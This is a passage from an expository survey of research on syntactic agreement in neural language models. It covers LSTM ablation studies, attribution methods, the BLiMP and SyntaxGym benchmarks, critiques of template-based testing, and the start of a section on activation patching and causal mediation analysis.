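| NounPP | *near the car* |
| NounPPAdv | *near the car kindly* |

A program filled the templates from short word lists, including 20 nouns for people and 15 verbs, and produced 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural. Lakretz and colleagues left out agreement across relative clauses because these clauses contain a second verb with its own subject. They scored the LSTM's choice of verb as in earlier tests.

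They then set one of the 1,300 units to zero, repeated the tests, restored the unit and went on to the next. Two units stood out, 776 and 988, both in the second layer. The table gives the LSTM's percentage accuracy on the NounPP sentences. A dash means accuracy dropped by less than 10%.

| Beginning of the sentence | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the boy near the car* | 99.2 | – | – |
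| *the boy near the cars* | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| *the boys near the car* | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| *the boys near the cars* | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Removing unit 776 reduced the LSTM's accuracy to chance when a singular noun followed a plural subject, and removing unit 988 did the same when a plural noun followed a singular subject. No other unit had a comparable effect. Because each unit mattered for only one kind of subject, Lakretz and colleagues call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit. On the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit made little difference. Tests on natural sentences alone would therefore have missed the singular unit, which the researchers cite as a reason for using constructed sentences.

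Both units work roughly as the design of an LSTM would suggest. In the singular unit, the input gate opens at a singular subject and lets the subject's number into the cell state. The gate then closes almost completely, so the attractor cannot overwrite the stored number, and the forget gate stays close to 1 until the verb. The plural unit does the same for plural subjects. The two units' outgoing weights push the logits of singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions.

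Removing either unit had little effect on the Simple, Adv and 2Adv sentences, which have no second noun before the verb. Lakretz and colleagues traced this to ten other units that store the number of the most recent noun. Removing those ten reduced accuracy on these sentences more than removing random groups of ten did. The LSTM thus stores number in two sets of units, and only the first two units keep the subject's number when an attractor comes before the verb.

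### A unit that follows the structure of the sentence

The plural unit can hold its value until the verb only if something controls its gates. To find what does, Lakretz and colleagues searched for units that track syntactic depth, which they measured as the number of phrases still open at each word. In *Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing*, depth climbs to 6 at *teachers* and falls to 2 at *are*. Depth tends to grow with a word's position in the sentence, so they selected examples in which the two were unrelated. A regression that predicted depth from the activations of all the units explained 85% of the variation in unseen sentences, and a small group of units had unusually large weights.

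A regression has the same weakness as a classifier, so they also removed these units together. In most conditions with an attractor, this reduced accuracy significantly more than removing random groups of the same size. The difference narrowly missed significance for *the boys near the car*.

The activation of one member of the group, unit 1150, stayed high from the subject to the verb and dropped right after, even when a relative clause with another verb came in between. Its connections to the two number units were among the strongest those units received, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates. When unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes both number units to keep their contents and block new input. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the LSTM's success on agreement cannot be entirely due to superficial shortcuts. The evidence about unit 1150 is less direct than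 the evidence about the number units, because the ablation covered the whole group and unit 1150's individual role is inferred from activations and weights.

### Twenty Italian networks

Kuncoro and colleagues had shown that LSTMs with nearly equal perplexity can differ widely on agreement, so two units in one network might have been an accident of training. Lakretz and colleagues reported that their main findings held for other random starting points. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) ran a larger check in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They took the Italian LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, trained 19 more like it, and removed each network's most important units one by one. With a plural subject and a singular attractor, removing fewer than four units brought every network's accuracy down to chance, and on average two were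 enough. Removing more pushed accuracy below chance, so the networks usually chose the singular verb.

They also used the mechanism to make a prediction about new sentences, one that accuracies on the old sentences would hardly have suggested. If only a few units can carry number past an attractor, the LSTM should fail when it has to carry the number of two nouns at once. An English equivalent of their test sentences is *The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters*. The number units hold the number of *boy* until *knows*, so no reliable units are left to carry the number of *farmer* past *fathers* to *watches*. As predicted, the network failed on the inner verb, scoring below chance. Italian speakers also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance.

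### Dividing up the credit

In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) analysed the same LSTM with attribution, which assigns each word or route through the network a share of the credit for a prediction. Using the templates of Lakretz and colleagues, they separated the subject's contribution to the logits from all other contributions, including those of the constants that the LSTM adds at each gate. The logits for plural verbs came mostly from the plural subject, but much of the support for singular verbs came from other words and the constants. When the researchers kept only the constants' contribution, the singular verb scored higher than the plural in at least 93% of the NounPP sentences. The singular is this network's default, even though the plural verb forms in the test were over five times as common in its training text.

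Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, traced how the subject's number reaches the verb. They averaged the word vectors for, say, *boy* and *boys* to get a number-neutral noun, then moved gradually from it to the real subject. At each step they measured the gradient of the correct verb's score minus the incorrect verb's score. The chain rule splits this gradient into a sum over all the paths through the gates. The longest template has more than 40,000 such paths, and one consistently contributed the most, between 3% and 7% of the positive total. This path enters the second layer's cell state at the subject and stays there until the verb.

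Within that path, the two units with the most credit were the plural and singular units of Lakretz and colleagues. Two different methods had therefore led to the same two units out of 650, which is good evidence that the units matter. But Lu and colleagues disagreed with Lakretz and colleagues about what the units do. They found that both units contributed for singular and plural subjects alike, and also when the verb came straight after the subject. They suspect that zero was the wrong replacement value in the ablations, because a unit's neutral state between singular and plural need not be zero.

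Lu and colleagues also explained the errors differently. Lakretz and colleagues had noticed, but not measured, that the two number units almost always held the right number even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb, and they suspected interference from the ten short-range units. Lu and colleagues found that the attractor sends its own number along the same main path as the subject, only more weakly. In a further test, they replaced activations with their averages. Accuracy on NounPP sentences fell from 87% to 51% when they did this to the path from the subject, and rose to 93% when they did it to the path from the attractor. The second change corrected about half of the errors, which supports their account.

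Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, applied attribution to the sentence templates of Marvin and Linzen. The method takes the logit difference between the two verb forms and divides it among the inputs, working backwards layer by layer and word by word. If a unit sums 3 from one input and 1 from another, three quarters of its credit goes to the first. The LSTM was more accurate on templates where the subject more often received the largest share (correlation 0.65). In object relative clauses, such as *The officers that the parents hate*, the nearer noun received the largest share more often than the subject did, and accuracy was low.

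In two-word beginnings such as *The senators*, the noun received more of the credit than *The* in only 65% of cases, even though *The* is the same for singular and plural. Hao also found that Marvin and Linzen had written their test sentences entirely in lower case, which was a flaw because this LSTM treats *The* and *the* as different words. Capitalising the first letter raised accuracy on agreement across a prepositional phrase from 65% to 84%, probably because *The* marks the start of a sentence and so makes the next noun a likely subject.

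### Removing, nudging and copying

Attribution can explain a prediction without changing anything in the network. Removing a unit or nudging a state with a classifier does change something, as activation patching does, but the new value comes from a different source. For example, suppose the LSTM reads *The boys near the car*, with *greet* and *greets* as candidates for the next word. Let *x* be this beginning, *x*′ be *The boy near the car*, and *z*(*x*) be the plural unit's activation on *x*.

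- Removing: *z*(*x*) becomes 0.
- Nudging: *z*(*x*) becomes *z*(*x*) plus a small step that a classifier determines.
- Copying: *z*(*x*) becomes *z*(*x*′).

Only copying uses *x*′. Setting an activation to zero doesn't require running the network on another input. Nudging it depends on the classifier's weights and the correct label. The classifier learned those weights from many other sentences, but none of them has to match *x*.

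Ablating a unit shows whether the network depends on it but not what it contributes. Lakretz and colleagues could call 776 a plural unit only because they compared the effects of removing it for singular and plural subjects. *Causal Abstraction* compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer a brain region's function from what goes wrong after it is damaged. The result also depends on what the network does without the signal. In the Italian networks, losing the plural signal biased their predictions towards singular verbs.

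A researcher who nudges the state towards "plural" or "singular" knows what the change is meant to represent, and can check whether the verb's number changes to match. The weak point is the classifier, which may capture only part of the information the network uses, so a failed nudge proves little. The nudge also moves the state an arbitrary distance along a learned direction, and may produce a state that no real sentence would.

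Copying avoids both problems for a single activation, because the network itself computed the new value while processing ordinary English. Like the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, the two inputs match closely, and they differ only in the number of the subject. If *greets* becomes more likely relative to *greet* after the copy, that difference must be the cause.

The close match between *x* and *x*′ also limits what copying can find. Unit 1150 tracks sentence structure, which is the same in both, so its activation should be almost the same too. Copying it would then change almost nothing, although removing the group of units it belongs to does harm agreement. Detecting it by copying would require two beginnings that differ in structure, like *The toys of the boy* and *The toys that the boy*, which Linzen and colleagues had used for their plots in 2016. Copying only the plural unit from *x*′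 should do little more than remove the plural signal, because a singular subject leaves that unit largely inactive. Making the LSTM prefer *greets* would probably require copying the singular unit as well.

None of these LSTM studies copied an activation from one sentence to its counterpart, though Lu and colleagues came close when they built their neutral noun from the singular and plural forms. The paired sentences needed for this already existed, because Lakretz and colleagues had generated singular and plural versions of every template. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) cites the LSTM experiments as earlier causal analyses of agreement. It reused Lakretz and colleagues' templates and vocabulary, with additions, to build prompts for transformers.

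## BLiMP, SyntaxGym and the first tests of transformers, 2019 to 2021

While some researchers were studying the internal workings of an LSTM, others began testing transformers on the same agreement sentences. There was reason to expect poor results. Unlike an LSTM, a transformer such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, gets word order only from a vector that marks each word's position. Tran and colleagues had already found that a network built on attention made more agreement errors than a recurrent one. Yoav Goldberg, one of the three researchers behind the 2016 Wikipedia test, expected BERT to fail as well.

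### BERT fills in the verb

Google trained BERT to fill in hidden words in a text from the words on both sides, so a researcher cannot stop before the verb and see which word it predicts next. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, gave it the whole sentence with only the verb hidden, as in *the game that the guard hates ___ bad*, and compared its scores for *is* and *are* in the gap. He took his sentences from the three earlier tests: the Wikipedia sentences of 2016, the nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, and the templates of Marvin and Linzen.

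The words after the verb can reveal whether it should be singular or plural. In *The cats ___ pets*, the plural *pets* is enough to choose *are*. Goldberg therefore dropped the items with *is* and *are* from the Wikipedia and nonsense sentences, but kept them in the templates, which contain no such clues. He also dropped the negative polarity items, because the sentences in those pairs differ in more than one place. He could only use verbs whose singular and plural forms were both single tokens in BERT's vocabulary. This excluded *swims* and *admires*, which removed 23,368 of the 152,300 template pairs.

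BERT did well on almost every test. The smaller of its two versions chose the right verb in 97% of the Wikipedia sentences with one attractor and 97% of those with four. On the nonsense sentences it scored 83%, compared with 74% for the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues. On the templates, it scored 85% across a prepositional phrase and 89% across an object relative clause, where Marvin and Linzen's LSTM had scored 57% and 50%. People had scored 85% on both. BERT was clearly worse than the LSTM only in reported clauses (83% against 99%), and Goldberg suspects the LSTM had overfitted to that construction. The larger version of BERT was often slightly less accurate than the smaller one.

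Goldberg warns that these figures are not strictly comparable. BERT could use the end of the sentence, and Google had trained it on books as well as Wikipedia. Its training data may have included some of the Wikipedia test sentences, though not the nonsense or template ones. The size of BERT's lead also depends on the LSTM it is compared with. In the same year, the better-trained LSTM of Kuncoro and colleagues reached 89% across a prepositional phrase, above BERT's 85%. Goldberg's results show that a network can learn agreement without reading the sentence word by word, but they do not prove that transformers are better at agreement than LSTMs.

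Comparing two forms of one word is a lenient test, since thousands of other words could fill the gap. In *Does BERT agree?*, Bacon and Regier (2019) made the test stricter by comparing all the words of the right part of speech that had the correct grammatical features with all those that did not. An average example involved 1,468 words, where Goldberg had used two. They also extended the test to 26 languages. According to a summary in *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests* (2020), BERT became less accurate as the number of distracting nouns and the distance between the agreeing words grew.

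### BLiMP

By 2019, every group that tested models on minimal pairs had its own sentences and its own way of scoring them, and most of the work was about a few phenomena. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, to cover much more of English grammar with one method. It consists of 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Each set, called a paradigm, isolates one contrast, and the paradigms fall into 12 categories. Besides agreement, reflexives, polarity items and filler-gap dependencies, these include the match between a determiner and its noun (*that chair*, not *that chairs*), irregular participles, and argument structure (the kinds of subject and object a verb can take).

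Linguists on the team wrote a template for each paradigm, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items, compared with fewer than 200 in Marvin and Linzen's work. Each item has labels for its grammar and meaning, so that the program can give a verb a suitable subject and object. BLiMP still contains some odd sentences, such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*. Warstadt and colleagues argue that these are not a problem, because both members of the pair are equally odd.

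To check the pairs, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five from every paradigm and pick the more acceptable sentence. The majority agreed with BLiMP's label on 96.4% of the pairs. Individuals agreed 88.6% of the time, and the team used this figure as the human score. They threw out two further paradigms because people disagreed with the labels too often.

They tested four models that read from left to right, so they could compare the probabilities of complete sentences. A 5-gram model was trained on 3.1 billion tokens of text, and the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues on 83 million tokens of Wikipedia. Transformer-XL was trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, and OpenAI had trained GPT-2-large on web pages, roughly 8 billion tokens by the team's estimate. The table gives percentage accuracy overall and for seven of the categories, including the weakest; guessing would score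 50%.

| Category and example (acceptable / unacceptable) | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 67 paradigms** | 61.2 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Subject-verb agreement: *These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla* | 60.3 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Reflexive agreement: *Many girls insulted themselves / herself* | 47.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
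| Argument structure: *Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark* | 71.9 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Filler-gap: *Brett knew what / that many waiters find* | 60.2 | 73.9 | 66.6 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Quantifiers: *No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys* | 53.5 | 64.5 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Negative polarity: *The truck has clearly / ever tipped over* | 45.5 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Islands: *Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes?* | 57.2 | 46.6 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

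Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of. For example, English speakers can move *which bikes* to the front of a question, but not *which* alone. The LSTM and Transformer-XL scored slightly below chance on islands. GPT-2 scored 14 points below humans on islands, but close to the human score or above it on agreement.

A category average can hide uneven results. With an attractor present, accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell by 22 points for GPT-2 and 20 for the LSTM, but only 5 for Transformer-XL. In the filler-gap category, the models mostly succeeded when the bad sentence had *what* but no gap, and failed when it had a gap but no question word. A model that had learned how *what* and the gap depend on each other should have managed both. Warstadt and colleagues therefore advise against drawing conclusions about a rule from a single paradigm.

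### Training text and scoring

Warstadt and colleagues attributed GPT-2's lead mainly to its training text. The LSTM and Transformer-XL have very different designs but learned from similar amounts of Wikipedia. Their overall scores were almost the same, and their accuracies across the 67 paradigms correlated at 0.9. Model size seemed to matter little, since four versions of GPT-2, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, scored within about a point of one another.

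They also retrained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on samples of 125,000 to 64 million tokens. Each doubling of the training text raised the LSTM's accuracy by about 6 points on reflexive agreement but only 0.4 points on islands. They calculated that at this rate of improvement, both models would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on the hardest categories.

Their own table already gave a reason to doubt this forecast. GPT-2 was trained on about 80 times as much text as Transformer-XL, or a little over six doublings. At Transformer-XL's rate of 0.39 points per doubling, this should have added two or three points on islands, but GPT-2 was 22 points ahead. The models differed in other ways too, so the extra text may not explain the whole gap, but the result suggests that slow improvement on small samples is a poor guide to improvement with more text.

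Warstadt and colleagues then compared full-sentence scoring with two alternatives on the paradigms that allow the comparison. The one-prefix method, in use since 2016, compares the probabilities of two words after the same beginning. The two-prefix method compares the probability of the same word after two different beginnings, as in *The cat eats* and *The cats eats*.

The three methods gave similar averages, so the team saw no problem in using full sentences throughout. But Transformer-XL did much worse on agreement and reflexives with full sentences, probably because words after the critical one, though irrelevant to the rule, often changed which sentence scored higher.

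The two-prefix method is close to the prompt pairs of later patching experiments. It compares the probability of the same verb after *key* and after *keys*, a column of the grid, whereas the one-prefix method compares *is* and *are* after the same noun, a row. A researcher could have copied activations from *The cat* to *The cats* without writing a new sentence. Warstadt and colleagues, who credit the method to earlier work by Wilcox and colleagues, were instead looking for the best way to score grammaticality.

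### SyntaxGym: items, conditions and regions

Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that pairs have limits. A test of whether a model has learned about islands should separately vary whether the sentence contains an island and whether a question word has moved out of that position, which takes four sentences. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) built its tests around such designs, which are common in psycholinguistics. *SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper by the same team, presented a website and two command-line tools that let others run the tests, since few people have both the linguistic and the technical skills to build their own.

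The 34 test suites fall into six groups: agreement, licensing (which covers reflexives and polarity items), centre embedding, long-distance dependencies, garden-path effects, and gross syntactic expectation, such as the expectation of a main clause after *When the doctor arrived*. The team called these groups circuits, a usage unrelated to later researchers' use of the word for parts of a network that carry out a task.

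Each suite consists of 20 to 30 items, according to *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension* (2020). An item is a set of closely matched sentences, one for each condition of the experiment. There are usually four conditions and sometimes two. The sentences are divided into regions that line up across conditions, so that one can compare the surprisal of the same region in different versions. Here is an agreement item:

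| Condition | Subject | Modifier | Verb | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *The author* | *near the senators* | *is* | *good* |
| B | *The author* | *near the senators* | *are* | *good* |
| C | *The authors* | *near the senator* | *are* | *good* |
| D | *The authors* | *near the senator* | *is* | *good* |

The success criterion states which surprisals should be lower. If S_A(verb) is the surprisal of the verb region in condition A, the criterion for this item is

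S_A(verb) < S_B(verb) and S_C(verb) < S_D(verb)

Suppose a model assigns *is* a surprisal of 2 bits and *are* 4 bits after the singular subject, and *is* 3 bits and *are* 3.5 bits after the plural one. The first inequality holds because 2 is less than 4, but the second fails because 3.5 is more than 3, so the whole item counts as wrong. A suite's score is the share of its items that meet the full criterion. A model that always favours the singular verb would get half of Marvin and Linzen's pairs right but would score zero here. If the four surprisals were in random order, each inequality would hold half the time, and both would hold in a quarter of the items.

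In this example the model did respond to the change of nouns. The advantage of *is* fell from 2 bits in the first context to half a bit in the second. The pass mark doesn't reflect that shift, but researchers can calculate it from the four surprisals. The item also contains two grammatical contexts that require different verbs, which is why Arora and colleagues could later turn such items into prompt pairs.

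Other criteria compare differences, as *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (2021) explains. A garden-path sentence shows why this is useful. In *The nurse sent the letter smiled*, readers first take *sent* as the main verb and stumble at *smiled*. Adding *who was* before *sent* removes the problem. But those two words might make *smiled* easier to predict in any sentence, so one needs a second comparison with a verb form that cannot mislead:

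- A: *The nurse sent the letter smiled*
- B: *The nurse who was sent the letter smiled*
- C: *The nurse given the letter smiled*
- D: *The nurse who was given the letter smiled*

The prediction, measured at *smiled*, is S_A − S_B > S_C − S_D, meaning that leaving out *who was* should raise surprisal more with *sent* than with *given*. All four sentences are grammatical, and the critical word is the same in each. A test like this measures how a model handles a temporary ambiguity, which comparing a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one could not reveal. *A Targeted Assessment* tested the same inequalities on people, using reaction times instead of surprisal, with sixteen suites adapted from the original set.

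Hu, Gauthier and colleagues trained several types of model on 1 to 40 million words. Model type affected scores more than the amount of text did, and purely sequential models such as LSTMs did worse than the others. This need not contradict the BLiMP study, which credited training text, because that argument rests on the jump from about 100 million tokens to 8 billion, far beyond the range of these training runs. The SyntaxGym team also ran the suites on pretrained models, including GPT-2 and GPT-2-XL, which were trained on the same roughly 8 billion tokens of web text.

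Hu, Gauthier and colleagues also found that lower perplexity did not guarantee a higher syntactic score. In Marvin and Linzen's study, the model with the better perplexity had also been better at grammar, but they compared only three models, while Hu, Gauthier and colleagues tested more architectures. The later result supports the original case for targeted tests.

*Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models* (Pérez-Mayos et al., 2021) adapted 11 of the existing English suites to Spanish and added 15 new ones. *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers* (2024), a study of language models that parse each sentence as they process it, still used the 34 English suites.

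### Which verbs to test

A template test of agreement uses a handful of verbs that the researcher has picked. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that such a test may show neither whether the model can inflect any verb correctly in a given context nor whether the verbs it would actually produce there are correct.

They proposed a separate metric for each. Let *c* be the context, L a large list of verbs, and ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ the correct and incorrect forms of a verb ℓ. The equally weighted score (EW) is the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable:

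EW = (number of verbs in L with P(ℓ₊ | c) > P(ℓ₋ | c)) / (number of verbs in L)

The model-weighted score (MW) is the share of probability that goes to correct forms:

MW = Σ P(ℓ₊ | c) / Σ [P(ℓ₊ | c) + P(ℓ₋ | c)], summed over all verbs in L

If *be* and *exist* were the only verbs, a model might continue *The keys to the cabinet* with *are* at a probability of 0.6, *is* at 0.1, *exist* at 0.1 and *exists* at 0.2. It would pass a test that uses only *be*. Its EW score would be 0.5, because it gives the correct form the higher probability for only one of the two verbs. Its MW score would be 0.7, the probability that a verb sampled from its predictions is correct.

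Newman and colleagues compiled a list of 3,562 verbs, though they could use only about a third of it for any one model, because both forms had to be single tokens. They ran the templates of Marvin and Linzen and the BLiMP agreement pairs on GPT-2-XL, two versions of BERT, and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. These are some of the percentages for GPT-2-XL:

| Templates | Standard test | EW | MW |
|---|---|---|---|
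| Simple agreement | 100 | 86 | 90 |
| In a reported clause | 89 | 65 | 96 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| Across an object relative clause | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| BLiMP agreement | 91 | 75 | 82 |

EW was almost always lower than the standard score, so the usual test verbs had overstated how systematic the models were. Part of the gap may be an artefact. After *The officer*, a left-to-right model may treat *experience* as a noun, as in *The officer experience is overwhelming*, in which case the bare form is not an error. But this does not explain why EW was also lower when a phrase or clause came before the verb.

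The failures were concentrated among verbs to which the models gave low probability in the context. With object relative clauses, one version of BERT had an EW above 94% on the verbs that made up the top 90% of its probability, but below 80% on those in the bottom 0.001%. The reverse problem also occurred. In *The senators that the skater ___ are young*, BERT got one of the three standard test verbs wrong, giving *like* a higher probability than *likes*. Yet it correctly inflected the four verbs it ranked most likely there, *meet*, *encounter*, *see* and *face*.

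Marvin and Linzen had seen a hint of this in 2018, when their LSTM was always right with *is* and *are* but often wrong with *swims*. The MW scores are reassuring for a researcher interested in the text a model will produce. The EW scores, which are lower, are the relevant ones for the claim that a model has learned agreement as a rule that applies to any verb.

### Shortcuts and implausible sentences

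Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, made a more basic complaint. The thousand sentences a template can produce all have nearly the same structure, so one trick may solve them all. Four of BLiMP's six paradigms for subject-verb agreement put the subject right before the verb. The other two have a distracting noun, but the subject always comes first, so a model that matched every verb to the first noun would get all six right. The reflexive agreement category has no distracting nouns.

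To test how well shortcuts could score, they wrote a simple rule for each paradigm, based on word order or the presence of a particular word. These rules averaged 84% on BLiMP, higher than GPT-2-large's score, and 94% on Zorro, a similar benchmark with a child's vocabulary. For example, the rule "choose the sentence whose third-last word is *the*" solves one Zorro paradigm.

They also trained two 5-gram models on speech addressed to children, one using words and the other parts of speech, and compared them with BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same material. At least one of the two 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on about a third of the BLiMP paradigms and almost half of those in Zorro.

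The hand-written rules' scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers wrote a different rule for each paradigm and knew which sentences were correct, whereas GPT-2 had to handle all 67 paradigms without such help. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues argue that a high score cannot rule out that a model uses these rules, but they do not claim that models do.

For agreement, the older templates can rule out more simple rules than BLiMP's can. In *The farmer that the parents love*, the verb *love* has to match the second noun, so matching the first noun gives the wrong answer. In *The farmer that the parents love swims*, the verb *swims* has to match the first noun, so matching the nearest noun gives the wrong answer. In Goldberg's test, BERT scored at least 95% on the first type and at least 85% on the second. Neither rule alone could produce both results. A more complicated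 rule that still falls short of English grammar might, and finding out would require looking at what the network computes.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues were also unconvinced by the BLiMP team's defence of odd sentences. They argued that implausibility may interact with the grammatical contrast, and that there was evidence it affects people's judgements even when they choose between two sentences. They recommended sentences that linguists had written by hand and many people had rated, and chose a collection called LI-Adger. It has 519 types of sentence from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, with eight plausible examples of each.

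On 2,391 pairs from this collection, every model they tested trailed people by more than it did on BLiMP. A model that predicted each word from only the two before it did as well as BabyBERTa, once they corrected its scores for sentence length and word frequency. The neural models were also less consistent than people. When eight sentences shared a structure and differed only in their words, people's ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' scores by 0.45 to 0.55.

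### What string probability can show

Behind these disputes is the question of whether the probability of a sentence is evidence about grammar at all. The 2025 theory of Hu and colleagues, in which probability depends on both the message and the presence of an error, gives an answer for pairs. Let *m* be the message, *s* its grammatical wording, and *s*′ the same wording with one error. If writers make errors with a small probability ε, then approximately

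ln P(s) ≈ ln P(m)

ln P(s′) ≈ ln P(m) + ln ε + ln A

A reflects how many different errors are possible and how common the messages are that could have led to a similar slip. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the message and leaves only −ln ε − ln A. An odd message, such as one about running around glaciers, lowers both probabilities by the same factor. The BLiMP team had made this argument informally.

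The result holds only if A stays roughly constant from pair to pair. It fails when the ungrammatical sentence is also one slip away from a much more common sentence than its partner. For example, *The moon emerge* is one slip away from its partner, *The moons emerge*, but also from the more common *The moon emerges*.

Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, including those of BLiMP and SyntaxGym. First, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together because the sentences share a message. They did, and the correlation was weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. Second, the difference in log probability should be larger where people see a larger difference in acceptability, and it was in both languages. This relationship should also weaken as the pairs become less well matched, which it did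 in English but not clearly in Chinese.

The third prediction concerns an objection by Evelina Leivada and colleagues. People can judge a single sentence without seeing a better version of it. If a model's probabilities reflected grammar, they argue, a cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones, and no such cut-off works. The theory predicts this failure, because differences between messages affect probability much more than a single error does. To measure how well probability separates the two groups, Hu and colleagues mixed all the sentences together and calculated how often a random grammatical sentence would score higher than a random ungrammatical one. For GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from Meta, the figure never exceeded 75%, even with corrections for length and word frequency. When the same models compared matched pairs, they were right about 80% of the time.

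Hu and colleagues also use the theory to reply to Vázquez Martínez and colleagues. If the two sentences in a pair convey different messages, a model may fail because of the messages and not the grammar, so loosely matched pairs can make it look worse than it is. Their example, from a collection that partly overlaps with LI-Adger, pairs a sentence that begins *The apples fell just a short fall* with the ungrammatical *The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence*.

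This answers the charge that low scores on such material prove ignorance of grammar, but it does not address shortcuts. A model that matched verbs to the first noun would give the correct sentence a higher probability in every BLiMP agreement pair, and under the theory, that would count as sensitivity to grammar. Tests therefore need varied sentence structures to guard against shortcuts, as well as matched messages to guard against mistaking low scores for ignorance of grammar.

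### Scores in 2026

BLiMP became the standard test. In Graichen and colleagues' review of work on transformers up to July 2025, 29 of the 337 articles used BLiMP and 3 used SyntaxGym. The BLiMP scores come from 25 articles and average 72%. This is lower than GPT-2-large's score in 2019, presumably because the average includes many models that were small or trained on little text.

The best results are much higher. In 7 of the 11 categories that the review compares, at least one model matches or beats people. Only 8 of the 368 category results are at or below chance. The categories that were hard in 2019 are still hard. The median score is above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for islands, polarity items, quantifiers, argument structure, binding, and control and raising (which concern the understood subjects of infinitives). Models that rank high in one category tend to rank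 high in the others, so most of the variation comes from how good a model is at syntax in general. Larger models and models with more training text usually score higher, and BERT-like models tend to beat left-to-right models.

How close this is to human performance depends on which human score is used. The review's comparison uses the scores of individual judges, which average 88.6%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, suggest that the majority vote, at 96%, might be a fairer standard. Each judge saw only 335 pairs, while a model is tested on all 67,000.

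Bazin and colleagues looked at the BabyLM challenge, a competition that since 2023 has asked researchers to train models on at most 10 or 100 million words, closer to what a child hears. The best entry, a cross between GPT and BERT, scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. GPT-2-large reached the same 81% after training on about 8 billion tokens, although the BabyLM models usually go through their text several times. Results like these largely undermine the 2019 estimate that human-level scores on the hardest categories would take more than 10²⁰ tokens, at least as a forecast for other architectures.

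Models trained on so little text do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. A left-to-right model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, a set of minimal pairs for such constructions. It scored barely above chance on the pairs that test question formation.

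## Swapping activations between two inputs, 2020 to 2021

In 2020, two groups began copying activations from one input to another, which the LSTM studies had not done. Both groups used transformers and studied questions outside grammar. One wanted to find the parts of GPT-2 responsible for its gender stereotypes, and the other wanted to know whether BERT had learned a particular rule of inference.

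### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used a method from statistics that separates direct from indirect effects. They explain the distinction with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug for a disease gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin.

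To separate the routes, one has to imagine patients whose aspirin intake does not match their treatment. Let Y(d, a) be a patient's health with drug status d (1 for taking the drug, 0 for not taking it) and aspirin intake a. Let A(d) be the amount of aspirin this patient would take under drug status d. The three effects are averages over all patients of these differences:

- total effect = Y(1, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0))
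- direct effect = Y(1, A(0)) − Y(0, A(0))
- indirect effect = Y(0, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0))

For the direct effect, patients take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, they don't take the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2019) restates Pearl's definitions of these effects as plain differences.

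Pearl calls these direct and indirect effects natural because each patient keeps their own aspirin habits. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, he imagines a manufacturer that wants to get rid of the headaches and needs to know whether the drug would still work. Giving everyone the same dose of aspirin would not answer this, since people also take aspirin for reasons unrelated to the drug. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had already defined the same direct effect in 1992 and called it "pure".

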